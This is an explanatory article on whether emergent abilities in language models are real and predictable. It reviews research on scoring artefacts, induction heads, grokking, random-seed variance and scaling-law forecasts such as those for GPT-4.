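Schaeffer drew a much bolder conclusion when speaking to Stanford HAI than he had in his paper. He said of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's, that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". But even if a jump is an artefact of scoring, it doesn't follow that researchers could have predicted it.

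To predict when an exact score will rise, a forecaster needs a smoother measure that already shows progress in small models, and a reliable way to convert it into the exact score. Wei and colleagues had such a measure, the loss, for their six tasks, but they could not use it to predict the model size at which the scores would rise sharply. Wei notes that researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, but could not predict some abilities even from a model trained with half the computation.

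Converting per-step accuracy into whole-task success can also magnify small errors. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to get 99% of steps right on a 100-step task. If the true figure is between 98.5% and 99.5%, the model will complete the whole task between 22% and 61% of the time. For many difficult tasks, nobody knows the steps. Windows on Theory points out that people may not be able to break a hard problem into simpler parts until someone has solved it, so a perfect forecast of the loss might not reveal which new problems a model will solve.

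Researchers can sometimes predict a larger model's performance from smaller models. Hu and colleagues used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that one with 2.4 billion would solve 5.99% of a set of programming problems, and it did. Their forecast for naming films from emojis was less accurate. They predicted 0.31%, and the actual score was 0.26%.

It would be equally wrong to assume that a genuine jump must be unpredictable. If an ability appears once the loss falls below a threshold η, and the loss follows a scaling law, a developer can calculate the model size at which this will happen. Du and colleagues give the formula:

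N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Here L∞ is the lower limit of the loss, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to smaller models. The difficulty is knowing η in advance, since Du and colleagues found it by observing models cross it.

Researchers have found at least one jump that is both genuine and predictable. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies of 320,000 people, which gave facts such as each person's birthplace and employer. When the share of biographies was fixed, models below a certain size could recall almost none of the facts, while those slightly above it recalled most of them. A similar jump appeared when the researchers fixed the model's size and increased the share of biographies. Longer training helped little below the threshold. One small model was trained on each biography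 about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. The jumps also appeared in the loss, so exact scoring did not create them.

Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing a model to someone packing a bag of limited size. Training fills the model's capacity with whatever reduces the loss most. Learning common patterns in web text reduces it more than learning facts about one obscure person, so a small model uses all its capacity on the web text. A larger model has room for the common patterns, and the remaining ones are so rare that learning the biographies reduces the loss more, so it starts to learn them in large numbers. The researchers derived a power law that links a model's size to the smallest share of biographies in its training data that it will learn from, and they confirmed it on the invented biographies and on real facts from Wikipedia. Anyone who knew that law could have predicted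 roughly when the jump would come, though the smaller models' scores would have given almost no sign of it.

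## What changes inside a network when an ability appears?

Test scores can stay flat until an ability suddenly appears, as they did with the invented biographies. Researchers compare the inside of a network before and after the jump to find out what changed. In several cases they have identified the parts responsible, and some of those parts began to form well before the scores rose.

### How attention heads work

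Most language models are transformers, networks that keep a list of numbers for each token of text and update it layer by layer. The ordinary neurons process each token separately, and components called attention heads carry information from one token to another.

For the current token, a head calculates a list of numbers called a query. For that token and every earlier one, it also calculates a list called a key. The more closely a token's key matches the query, the more weight the token gets, and the weights add up to 1. The head then combines information from these tokens in proportion to their weights. For example, if a head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.9 when the model reaches "she" in "Mary picked up the guitar because she", it will pass on mostly information about Mary.

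An attention head's pattern is the full set of weights it assigns to tokens. Training adjusts the parameters that produce the queries and keys, so a head that at first spreads its weight almost evenly can learn to concentrate it on particular tokens.

### Induction heads

The best-known example of an ability traced to attention heads is copying. Suppose a model splits the name "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again later in the text, "urs" is a good guess for the next token. Making that guess takes two heads in different layers. A "previous-token head" adds to each token some information about the one before it, which marks "urs" as following "D". When the model reaches the new "D", an "induction head" in a later layer finds the marked token, "urs", and raises its probability. The same rule works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence that wasn't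 in the model's training data.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured how much lower each model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which shows how well the model uses earlier text. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth training token, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the extra text typically multiplies the probability of the right token by 1.5. Induction heads formed in the same short period. The change caused a visible bump in the overall loss, although most individual abilities affect that average far too little to show.

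Two experiments suggest that this was more than a coincidence. One-layer models normally can't form induction heads, and they never showed the improvement. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a key could include information about the previous token, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. When they removed induction heads from small models that had attention heads but no ordinary neurons, almost all of the benefit from earlier text disappeared.

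The new ability also caused a new kind of mistake. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The models became worse at predicting "Potter" there because they now predicted "Dursley" again.

Lu and colleagues proposed that many emergent abilities are really in-context learning, but left open whether in-context learning itself appears suddenly. By this measure it does, but at about the same point in training and to about the same degree in models of very different sizes. It therefore can't explain by itself why some abilities appear only in large models. Larger models may use the same mechanism for more abstract matching. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that also matched words across English, French and German, or matched lines of the same type, such as a month followed by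 an animal.

Later experiments on small models reproduced the jump and began to explain its timing. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a transformer that stayed at about 50% accuracy on a copying task with two possible labels, then suddenly reached 99.99% as its induction heads formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a simplified transformer, the training time before induction heads form grows with the square of the length of the text, so doubling the length would make it about four times as long.

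### Grokking

Sometimes a network first memorises its training examples and much later learns the general rule, a change that researchers call grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, in which totals wrap around as they do on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The transformer added numbers from 0 to 112, with totals wrapping around at 113, so 100 plus 50 is 37.

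There are 12,769 possible sums on this clock. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training sums right but still failed on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

The researchers then worked out how the finished network does the sums. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. To do this, it represents a number a by the sine and cosine of wa, where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the two numbers with a formula from school trigonometry:

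cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Each possible answer c gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high. At frequency k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which widens the gap. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores 1.4.

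This is the kind of compact description that Krakauer and colleagues require before they call an ability emergent. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a striking example of principled understanding, which the paper does not find in induction heads. The explanation also passes a direct test. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its answers much worse, while removing everything else made them slightly better.

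Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They used two measures:

- Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output. It falls as the general method improves, even if memorised answers are still getting in the way.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when the five frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to depend on the general method instead of its memory.

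For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, it was building the general method. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary loss hardly moved on either the training sums or the unseen ones. The sudden improvement came between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the network discarded its memorised answers. Training included weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller parameters, and the general method needs smaller parameters than memorising thousands of separate sums. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never grokked.

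The hidden progress was real, but the researchers could measure it only because they had already analysed the finished network and knew which five frequencies to look for. They could not have used it to predict when the jump would come. Another network might need different measures, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit for the same sums.

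### Quiet features

Grokking depends on repeating a small set of examples, whereas language models see much of their training text only once or a few times. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for hidden progress in transformers that never saw an example twice. Their ten tasks included adding binary numbers and finding the shortest path between two points. As they increased training computation, the loss on six tasks stayed flat or fell slowly, then dropped steeply.

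A standard algorithm for such a task works out intermediate results, such as the 1 to carry in addition. Naidu and colleagues trained probes to detect these results in the network's internal activity. The probes could detect some of them while the loss was still flat, and the researchers call these "quiet features".

Binary addition shows how a network can make progress without reducing its loss. Each digit of the answer depends on the two digits above it and the carry. It is 1 if an odd number of these are 1, and otherwise 0. A network that has the carry and only one of the two digits still has a 50% chance of getting that digit of the answer right. The loss therefore doesn't fall until the network has all three. Changing the metric wouldn't reveal this progress, because the network's answers haven't improved.

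Erasing the carry feature from a network that had mastered 16-digit addition raised its loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random feature did almost nothing. A loss of 0.03 per digit is still low, but it cuts the chance of getting a whole 17-digit answer right to roughly 60%. Erasing another feature, a digit of the first number, made no difference to 16-digit sums but left the network slightly worse than guessing on 32-digit ones.

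Many quiet features also became harder to detect after the loss dropped, perhaps because the network had found another way to represent the same information. A developer monitoring one feature could see it fade just as the ability appeared.

### A leap between neighbouring checkpoints

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar changes in models trained on ordinary text. The study used Pythia, a public family of language models whose developers saved 154 checkpoints from each training run. It covered models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size.

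In the main test, the prompt contained a string of digits ending in 9, then the same string with the 9 missing. The ability counted as present once 9 was the model's most probable next token. Larger models learned the ability earlier on average, and some smaller ones never did. Even models of the same size differed widely in when they learned it.

Within a single training run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Probability gives partial credit, so exact scoring did not create this jump. But a graph of probability can hide early progress. A rise from 0.01% to 1% looks flat, although it reduces the loss on that token by 4.6 nats. The jump may also have been less sudden than it looks, because checkpoints for most of the run are 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart. It could have taken up to 0.7% of the run.

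Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether attention heads were responsible:

1. They gave the prompt to the checkpoint just after the leap and recorded the attention pattern of every head.
2. They gave the same prompt to the checkpoint just before the leap, but forced one head to use its later pattern. Everything else stayed as it was.
3. They repeated this for each head and picked the 16 that most raised the probability of the right answer. They left out heads that had only learned to put more weight on the first token of the text.
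4. They forced these heads to use their later patterns all at once.

This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, though no single head was enough to do so. The earlier checkpoint could already do most of what was needed with the right information, but its heads were not collecting it from the right tokens. Before the leap, two of the important heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one focused on the previous token and the other on the token to copy, much like the pair that Olsson and colleagues described.

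The researchers found the same pattern on three more tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and finishing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Before the leap, one head put a lot of weight on "John", and afterwards it put most of its weight on "Mary".

One weakness of the test is that the researchers chose the 16 heads by how much they helped on the same prompt used in the test. When they compared different prompts for the copying task in the largest model, the sets of important heads overlapped by only 23%, though that is nearly five times the overlap expected by chance. The leap also came at different times for different prompts, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually than the result for any one prompt.

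### Why some attention patterns are hard to find

Nobody knows the single correct attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also invented tasks where the correct pattern is known. In one, the model reads 16 random bits (zeros and ones) and has to produce 16 more. Each new bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The choice of three stays the same throughout training, but the model is not told which bits they are.

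A transformer with one layer and eight heads learned this task in jumps. The loss stayed level, dropped when the model learned one of the new bits, and levelled off again. During one such drop, two heads shifted together from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the right bits. When the researchers nudged every head towards the right bits from the start, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once, because the arithmetic was easy and nearly all the difficulty was in learning which bits to attend to.

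Finding the right bits is hard because, as with the carry, the training signal is weak. A head that has found two of the three bits gives the model no advantage, so training has little to reward until all three are in place. The number of possibilities probably matters too. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. This fits the finding that patterns using about half the bits were the hardest to learn. With 32 bits, the model almost always failed to learn the pattern within 10,000 steps unless each answer depended on just one bit or on all of them.

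Length alone can also make a simple pattern hard to find. In another task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. As the rows got longer, the model took longer to start improving, and with 512 cells it did not improve in 10,000 steps. With the same kind of nudge, it began to improve after about 100 steps regardless of row length.

These experiments suggest why larger models learn such abilities earlier. Adding heads improved performance on both tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches separately, so more heads give more chances of finding the right pattern. But adding layers made the 16-bit task harder to learn, and MLP-Mixer, a different type of network, learned it about ten times faster than a transformer. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends partly on the network's design.

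### A smooth curve made of small jumps

If abilities arrive in leaps, the smoothness of the overall loss needs an explanation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, developed the proposal that a model learns many separate skills, most of which affect the loss very little. They call the skills "quanta", after the fixed packets of energy in physics, and make three assumptions. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't. It learns the most useful ones first. And if the quanta are numbered from the most to the least often used, the frequency with which text calls for number k follows a power law:

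p(k) ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Suppose that every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount whenever the text calls for it. A model that has learned the first n quanta still loses out on all the rest, and adding up their frequencies gives:

L − L∞ ∝ n^(−α)

If each quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and this becomes the scaling law for loss. On this account, even a tenfold increase in size reduces loss only modestly because the additional skills are so rarely useful.

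Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks that appeared in the training data with power-law frequencies. The networks learned each task suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) repeated this with 64 tasks and found that the fall in average loss was 22.6 times as spread out as the fall in loss on a typical task.

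Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one size. For most, it improved at several sizes, which fits the theory only if those tokens depend on several quanta. They also sorted tokens into groups that seemed to need the same skill, such as continuing a numbered list. Group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, against a predicted −1.08, but the method was uncertain by at least 0.2. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and accept that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

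The original theory also assumes that skills are independent, although some clearly build on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls during training. Minniti and colleagues add dependencies, so that a network learns a skill sooner if the skill is often useful or if skills the network already has make it easier to learn. In one of their experiments, each of 32 tasks needed its own skill and one shared by all the tasks. On the task they highlight, the loss fell partway when the network learned the task's own skill, then stalled until it learned the shared one. Learning one widely shared skill might likewise complete several of a language model's abilities at about the same time.

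Loss can fall smoothly without any underlying jumps. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use two properties of text to predict how loss falls with more training data: how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text. Their formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the loss of models they trained on two collections of text. The smooth loss is therefore not evidence for the quantization model.

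### From small models to large ones

The evidence that a mechanism matters in large models is strongest for induction heads. Every model with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues trained, up to 13 billion parameters, went through the same change. But they rate their evidence as weaker for large models than for small ones, because they had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model and did not try removing the heads. Other mechanisms might have formed at the same time and produced much of the ability.

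The other experiments are further from today's systems. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one small network that does one kind of sum, and larger models use many more circuits on much harder tasks. Baherwani and colleagues' largest model had 410 million parameters, and they leave open whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities. A GPT-3 model of similar size could hardly add three-digit numbers, so their study doesn't cover the kind of jump that started the debate.

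An ability such as finding security flaws in software probably depends on many circuits. If these form at different times and each helps a little, the ability should improve gradually. If the ability requires all of them, it could appear suddenly when the last one forms, and tests of the model's answers might give little warning.

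## Would the same training produce the same abilities twice?

Most graphs of emergent abilities show a single model at each size, as GPT-3's arithmetic results do. But training starts from random parameters and uses the training text in a random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. If a different seed would have given a different result, a jump between two sizes may partly reflect chance differences between the two training runs.

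Researchers knew by 2019 that seeds could matter a great deal. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of Google's BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Scores on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, a difference that was almost impossible to predict from the ordinary test scores.

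### Two clusters of results

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues linked this kind of luck to emergence. They trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Each model wrote its answer backwards, starting with the ones digit, with hints marking the position of each digit. They trained 200 models at each size, changing only the seed.

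At many model sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one of failures and one of successes. As the models grew, the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped at a particular size.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that successful runs always score 90, failed runs always score 5, and the share of successes rises over four model sizes:

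| Model size | Successful runs | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 14 | 5 |
| Second | 45% | 43 | 5 |
| Third | 55% | 52 | 90 |
| Largest | 90% | 82 | 90 |

Between the second and third sizes, the odds of success barely change and the average rises by less than 9 points, but the typical run's score jumps from 5 to 90.

Suppose that many developers each train one model of every size, with all their results sampled from the same table. About 25% would see failures at the first two sizes and successes at the last two, so they would report that the ability emerges at the third size. Another 20% would report that it emerges at the second size, and 20% at the largest. About 31% would see a larger model fail after a smaller one had succeeded.

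Zhao and colleagues found this variety in a second task, which was to count from one number to another. When they compared models of different sizes that shared a seed, some seeds gave a steady rise and others a sudden jump. (Sharing a seed has no real meaning here, since the same number produces unrelated starting parameters in networks of different sizes.)

Luck could also explain some cases in which larger models do worse. On the counting task, the average score fell and then recovered as the networks got wider. The average among runs scoring above 50% rose throughout, so the dip occurred because fewer runs succeeded. Nobody has shown that the declines in large language models have the same cause.

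### Real jumps without a fixed threshold

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many jumps are artefacts of exact scoring, so Zhao and colleagues repeated their own analysis with a continuous measure. For each sum, they used the model's highest loss on any digit, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. The models still fell into two clusters, those that had learned to handle longer sums and those that hadn't.

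This counts against the view that a smoother metric will always turn a jump into a predictable curve. But it also weakens the idea that an ability switches on at a fixed model size. In the example above, the third size is special only because the odds pass one half there.

There was still a true threshold, at a smaller network size than the visible jump. Runs that were highly successful at addition appeared abruptly at three layers in networks with eight attention heads per layer, and at two heads per layer in networks with six layers. On the counting task, one-layer networks were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but all of them failed at longer sequences, regardless of width or random seed.

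The smallest model size at which an ability can appear is different from the size at which it becomes likely to appear. Someone who trains only one model per size can easily mistake the second for the first, and conclude that smaller models can't learn the ability when another training run might have produced it.

### The experiment with Qwen

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with existing models from the public Qwen2.5 family and replaced the parameters in the final attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then trained the whole network further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For the model with 0.5 billion parameters, they used 80 random seeds for each mixture.

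When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did that well when MMLU questions made up only 10% of the mixture, but its runs split in the same way at lower percentages.

The split at 10% also appeared in the loss. In a statistical test, a single-peaked distribution would produce so clear a split less than one time in a thousand (p < 0.001). The distribution of the runs' loss on their training data, by contrast, had one smooth peak.

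However, guessing on MMLU scores 25%, so a score near zero means the model did not produce valid answers. The two clusters therefore mostly separate runs that learned the multiple-choice format from runs that didn't. The researchers think learning this format also causes the jump on MMLU in ordinary models. If so, that jump is real but less impressive than a sudden gain in knowledge.

All 80 runs also started from the same pretrained network, apart from the replaced layers, so the experiment can't show how much they would have differed if each had been trained from scratch.

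### When larger models settle on different rules

A third experiment concerned English grammar. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a speaker moves the main verb's "does" to the front. A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead would write "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules, but other sentences gave indirect evidence of which was right.

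When 90% of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer models scored around 70% on test sentences where the rules gave different answers. Six-layer models applied a rule more consistently. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. A developer who checked only sentences like those in the training questions would have seen no difference between these models.

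Some runs may never settle on one rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) found that runs with certain seeds kept switching between the two rules, even though training loss and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed steady. For those runs, the result depended partly on when training stopped.

### Why size improves the odds

Extra neurons can improve a network's chances of finding the right pattern, just as extra attention heads may. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) studied a puzzle in which a network has to learn which few of many switches can each turn a light on or off. They ran 50 trials for each combination of neuron count and number of training examples. Adding neurons or examples raised the share of successful runs.

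Each neuron begins with random connections, and a few start in a good position to find the right switches. If one neuron in a thousand does, the chance that a network has at least one such neuron, and so succeeds, rises without a sharp threshold from about 10% with 100 neurons to 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000.

Edelman and colleagues also proved a limit on luck. If training is subject to worst-case noise, then for at least one choice of switches, and leaving out logarithmic factors:

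P(success) ≤ 2rTm / C(n,k)

Here r is the number of parameters, T the number of training steps, m the number of examples, and C(n,k) the number of ways to choose k switches from n. Doubling r, T or m doubles this ceiling, so a developer can improve the odds with more training steps or more examples as well as with a larger model.

The right training data can also make an ability more likely to appear. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that models trained on one-step and three-step reasoning problems, but no two-step ones, may learn the three-step problems unpredictably after long training. Including problems of intermediate difficulty makes such skills appear earlier and more reliably.

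Some sudden changes hardly depend on luck at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for when induction heads, the parts that let a model copy from earlier text, begin to form:

N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

N is the number of training tokens, B is the number of passages the model processes before each adjustment, C is the length of each passage in tokens, and T is a constant of about 570,000. Predictions and observations had a correlation of 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference, and the timing varied little when the researchers repeated six of the set-ups with two more random seeds. A developer can roughly calculate when this abrupt jump will happen before training starts.

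### Repeated training at larger scale

Other studies have found runs that either learn a task or don't. Some of the smaller Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues examined never learned to repeat a string of digits, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports a similar split in a small network trained to do algebra by trial and error, once the experiment was made ten times larger.

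Average scores on ordinary benchmarks look much steadier. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 Pythia runs, ten at each of five sizes, and found only two with unusual accuracy. Both were among the largest models and had sudden spikes in loss during training. But models with similar averages often gave different answers. Their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so on questions with four equally popular options, two models would agree about 62% of the time.

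Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used some of the same runs to test whether models grow more alike during training. The models became more alike early on, while they were learning how common each word is, then grew apart as they began to use context, and later slowly became more alike again. Larger models went through this last phase faster, while the smallest ended up about as different from one another as they had started. Predictions of rare words differed most, which suggests that size reduces the role of luck sooner for common skills than for unusual ones.

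In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, the largest repetition of pretraining among these studies, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the starting parameters. On most of the 13 benchmarks, the standard deviation between runs was below one percentage point. It would have been over 40 points if half the runs had scored 5% and the other half 90%.

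That is good evidence against large splits in what these models had already learned. It is much weaker evidence about abilities that are about to appear, because the models scored 26% on MMLU, about the same as guessing, and 4% on the GSM8K mathematics problems. When the researchers removed the lettered options and compared the probabilities of the answers, the models scored 37% on MMLU, so they had some of the knowledge but couldn't yet use the format. A 13-billion-parameter model trained for longer suddenly improved on the standard version at about 800 billion tokens, but the team trained only one, so nobody knows how much the timing would vary.

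*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, but repeated only a later stage of training, in which models practise writing code. Across three seeds, the standard deviation was about half a percentage point or less at 32 billion parameters, and 0.7 to 1 point at 7 billion.

Three runs, or even ten, can miss a less common outcome. If one run in ten fails to learn an ability, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all succeed and a 35% chance that ten will. The two-cluster result is well established in small networks. It is plausible for large ones, but nobody has run enough repetitions at the right moment to check.

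### One run of a very large model

A company that trains a single large model sees only one of the scores that the same training could produce. Suppose its model is the third size in the invented example. Even a forecaster who knew the whole table could say only that the model has a 55% chance of scoring 90. Predicting the average, 52, would be wrong by at least 38 points. Training more small models would give a better estimate of the odds, but no curve fitted to their scores could show whether the large model will score high or low.

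Ordinary noise between runs is easier to estimate. For *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion parameters, ten with different starting parameters and ten with the data in different orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also tended to fluctuate between the last checkpoints of a single run, so a developer can roughly measure a benchmark's noise without training twice. The researchers suggest that this noise sets a minimum error for any forecast of a larger model's score. But the method would probably miss a second cluster of runs, since a run that never learned an ability may fail at every late checkpoint.

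Whether a model will learn a particular ability is hardest to predict when the odds are near even, but the total number of abilities it will learn is easier to predict. If a model had an independent 50% chance of learning each of 1,000 abilities, it would probably learn between about 470 and 530 of them. A forecaster worried about one dangerous ability would still have only a 50% chance of predicting correctly whether the model would learn it.

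Once training is over, the company can test which abilities the model has, at least among those it thinks to test for. The results apply only to that model, so if the company trained another from scratch with the same data and settings but a new random seed, it would have to repeat the tests.

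## Can a larger model's abilities be forecast from smaller ones?

Before a company pays for a large training run, it usually trains much smaller models on similar data to estimate how the large one will turn out. This works well for loss, but abilities are harder to forecast, especially those the small models don't have.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known attempt is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company fitted a power law with a floor to the loss of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, then extended the curve to GPT-4. It made this prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. It measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

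OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python programs. This time the smaller models had used at most a thousandth of the computation. The formula was:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, C is the training computation, and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. If k is 0.2 and a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, ten times the computation would raise that to 23%, a hundred times to 40%, and a thousand times to 56%.

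The formula fails if a small model never solves the problem, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts, and left out the 15 hardest. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training finished. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one the company plotted, was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

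This is one of the most convincing forecasts in the field, because OpenAI recorded it in advance and extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in compute. But the smaller models could already write some of these programs. OpenAI acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict, such as answering the betting questions from the inverse scaling contest, where GPT-4 reversed the trend of larger models doing worse.

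### From the probability of an answer to a score

Multiple-choice tests look as if they should be easier to forecast than programming, since even a weak model gets some questions right. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain why they aren't. They followed the calculation that turns a model's loss into a score:

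1. The loss on the right answer gives the logarithm of its probability, out of everything the model could have written.
2. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the right answer's share.
4. The model scores a point if the right answer has the largest share.

For each question, the researchers measured how closely the result of each step correlated with training computation across a family of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 after step 1. Step 2 changed nothing, because the researchers compared only the order of the models, and undoing a logarithm doesn't change the order. After step 3, only about 40% of the questions were still above 0.75, and step 4 reduced that share further. The researchers found the same general pattern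 on the other benchmarks they tested, using five families of models.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. On a question with two options, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 1% and the wrong one 0.5%, with the rest going to responses that aren't among the options. The right answer has 67% of the probability given to the two options, so the model scores a point. A larger model might give the right answer 4% and the wrong one 6%. It is four times as likely to write the right answer, but that answer's share has dropped to 40%, so the model scores nothing.

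Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that larger models usually give more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one, perhaps because they get better at recognising what an answer would look like. But among cases with the same probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several powers of ten. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out this variation, because a model scores a point on a question only if no wrong option is more probable than the right one.

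Three of these researchers also wrote the 2023 paper that called emergent abilities a mirage, in which some jumps disappeared when performance was measured with the Brier score. In the later study, switching to the Brier score didn't make performance predictable again, because the score also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. Performance can therefore be hard to forecast even on a smooth metric. The researchers suggest predicting the probability of every option on every question separately, but they did not show that this can be done accurately.

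### How often the trend is smooth

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested a large set of models in 2024. They checked whether performance on each task improved predictably, following a simple curve as the loss fell. It did on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

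The result also depended on choices that seem harmless, such as which text researchers used to measure the models' loss. To compare models trained on different text, they have to measure loss on the same text. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of answering questions in a conversation. The models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner when they measured loss on C4, but the models trained on C4 seemed to improve sooner when they measured it on computer code.

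They then compared Gadre and colleagues' results with another group's on ten tasks that both had used, and found clearly different trends on three. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On another test, one group saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

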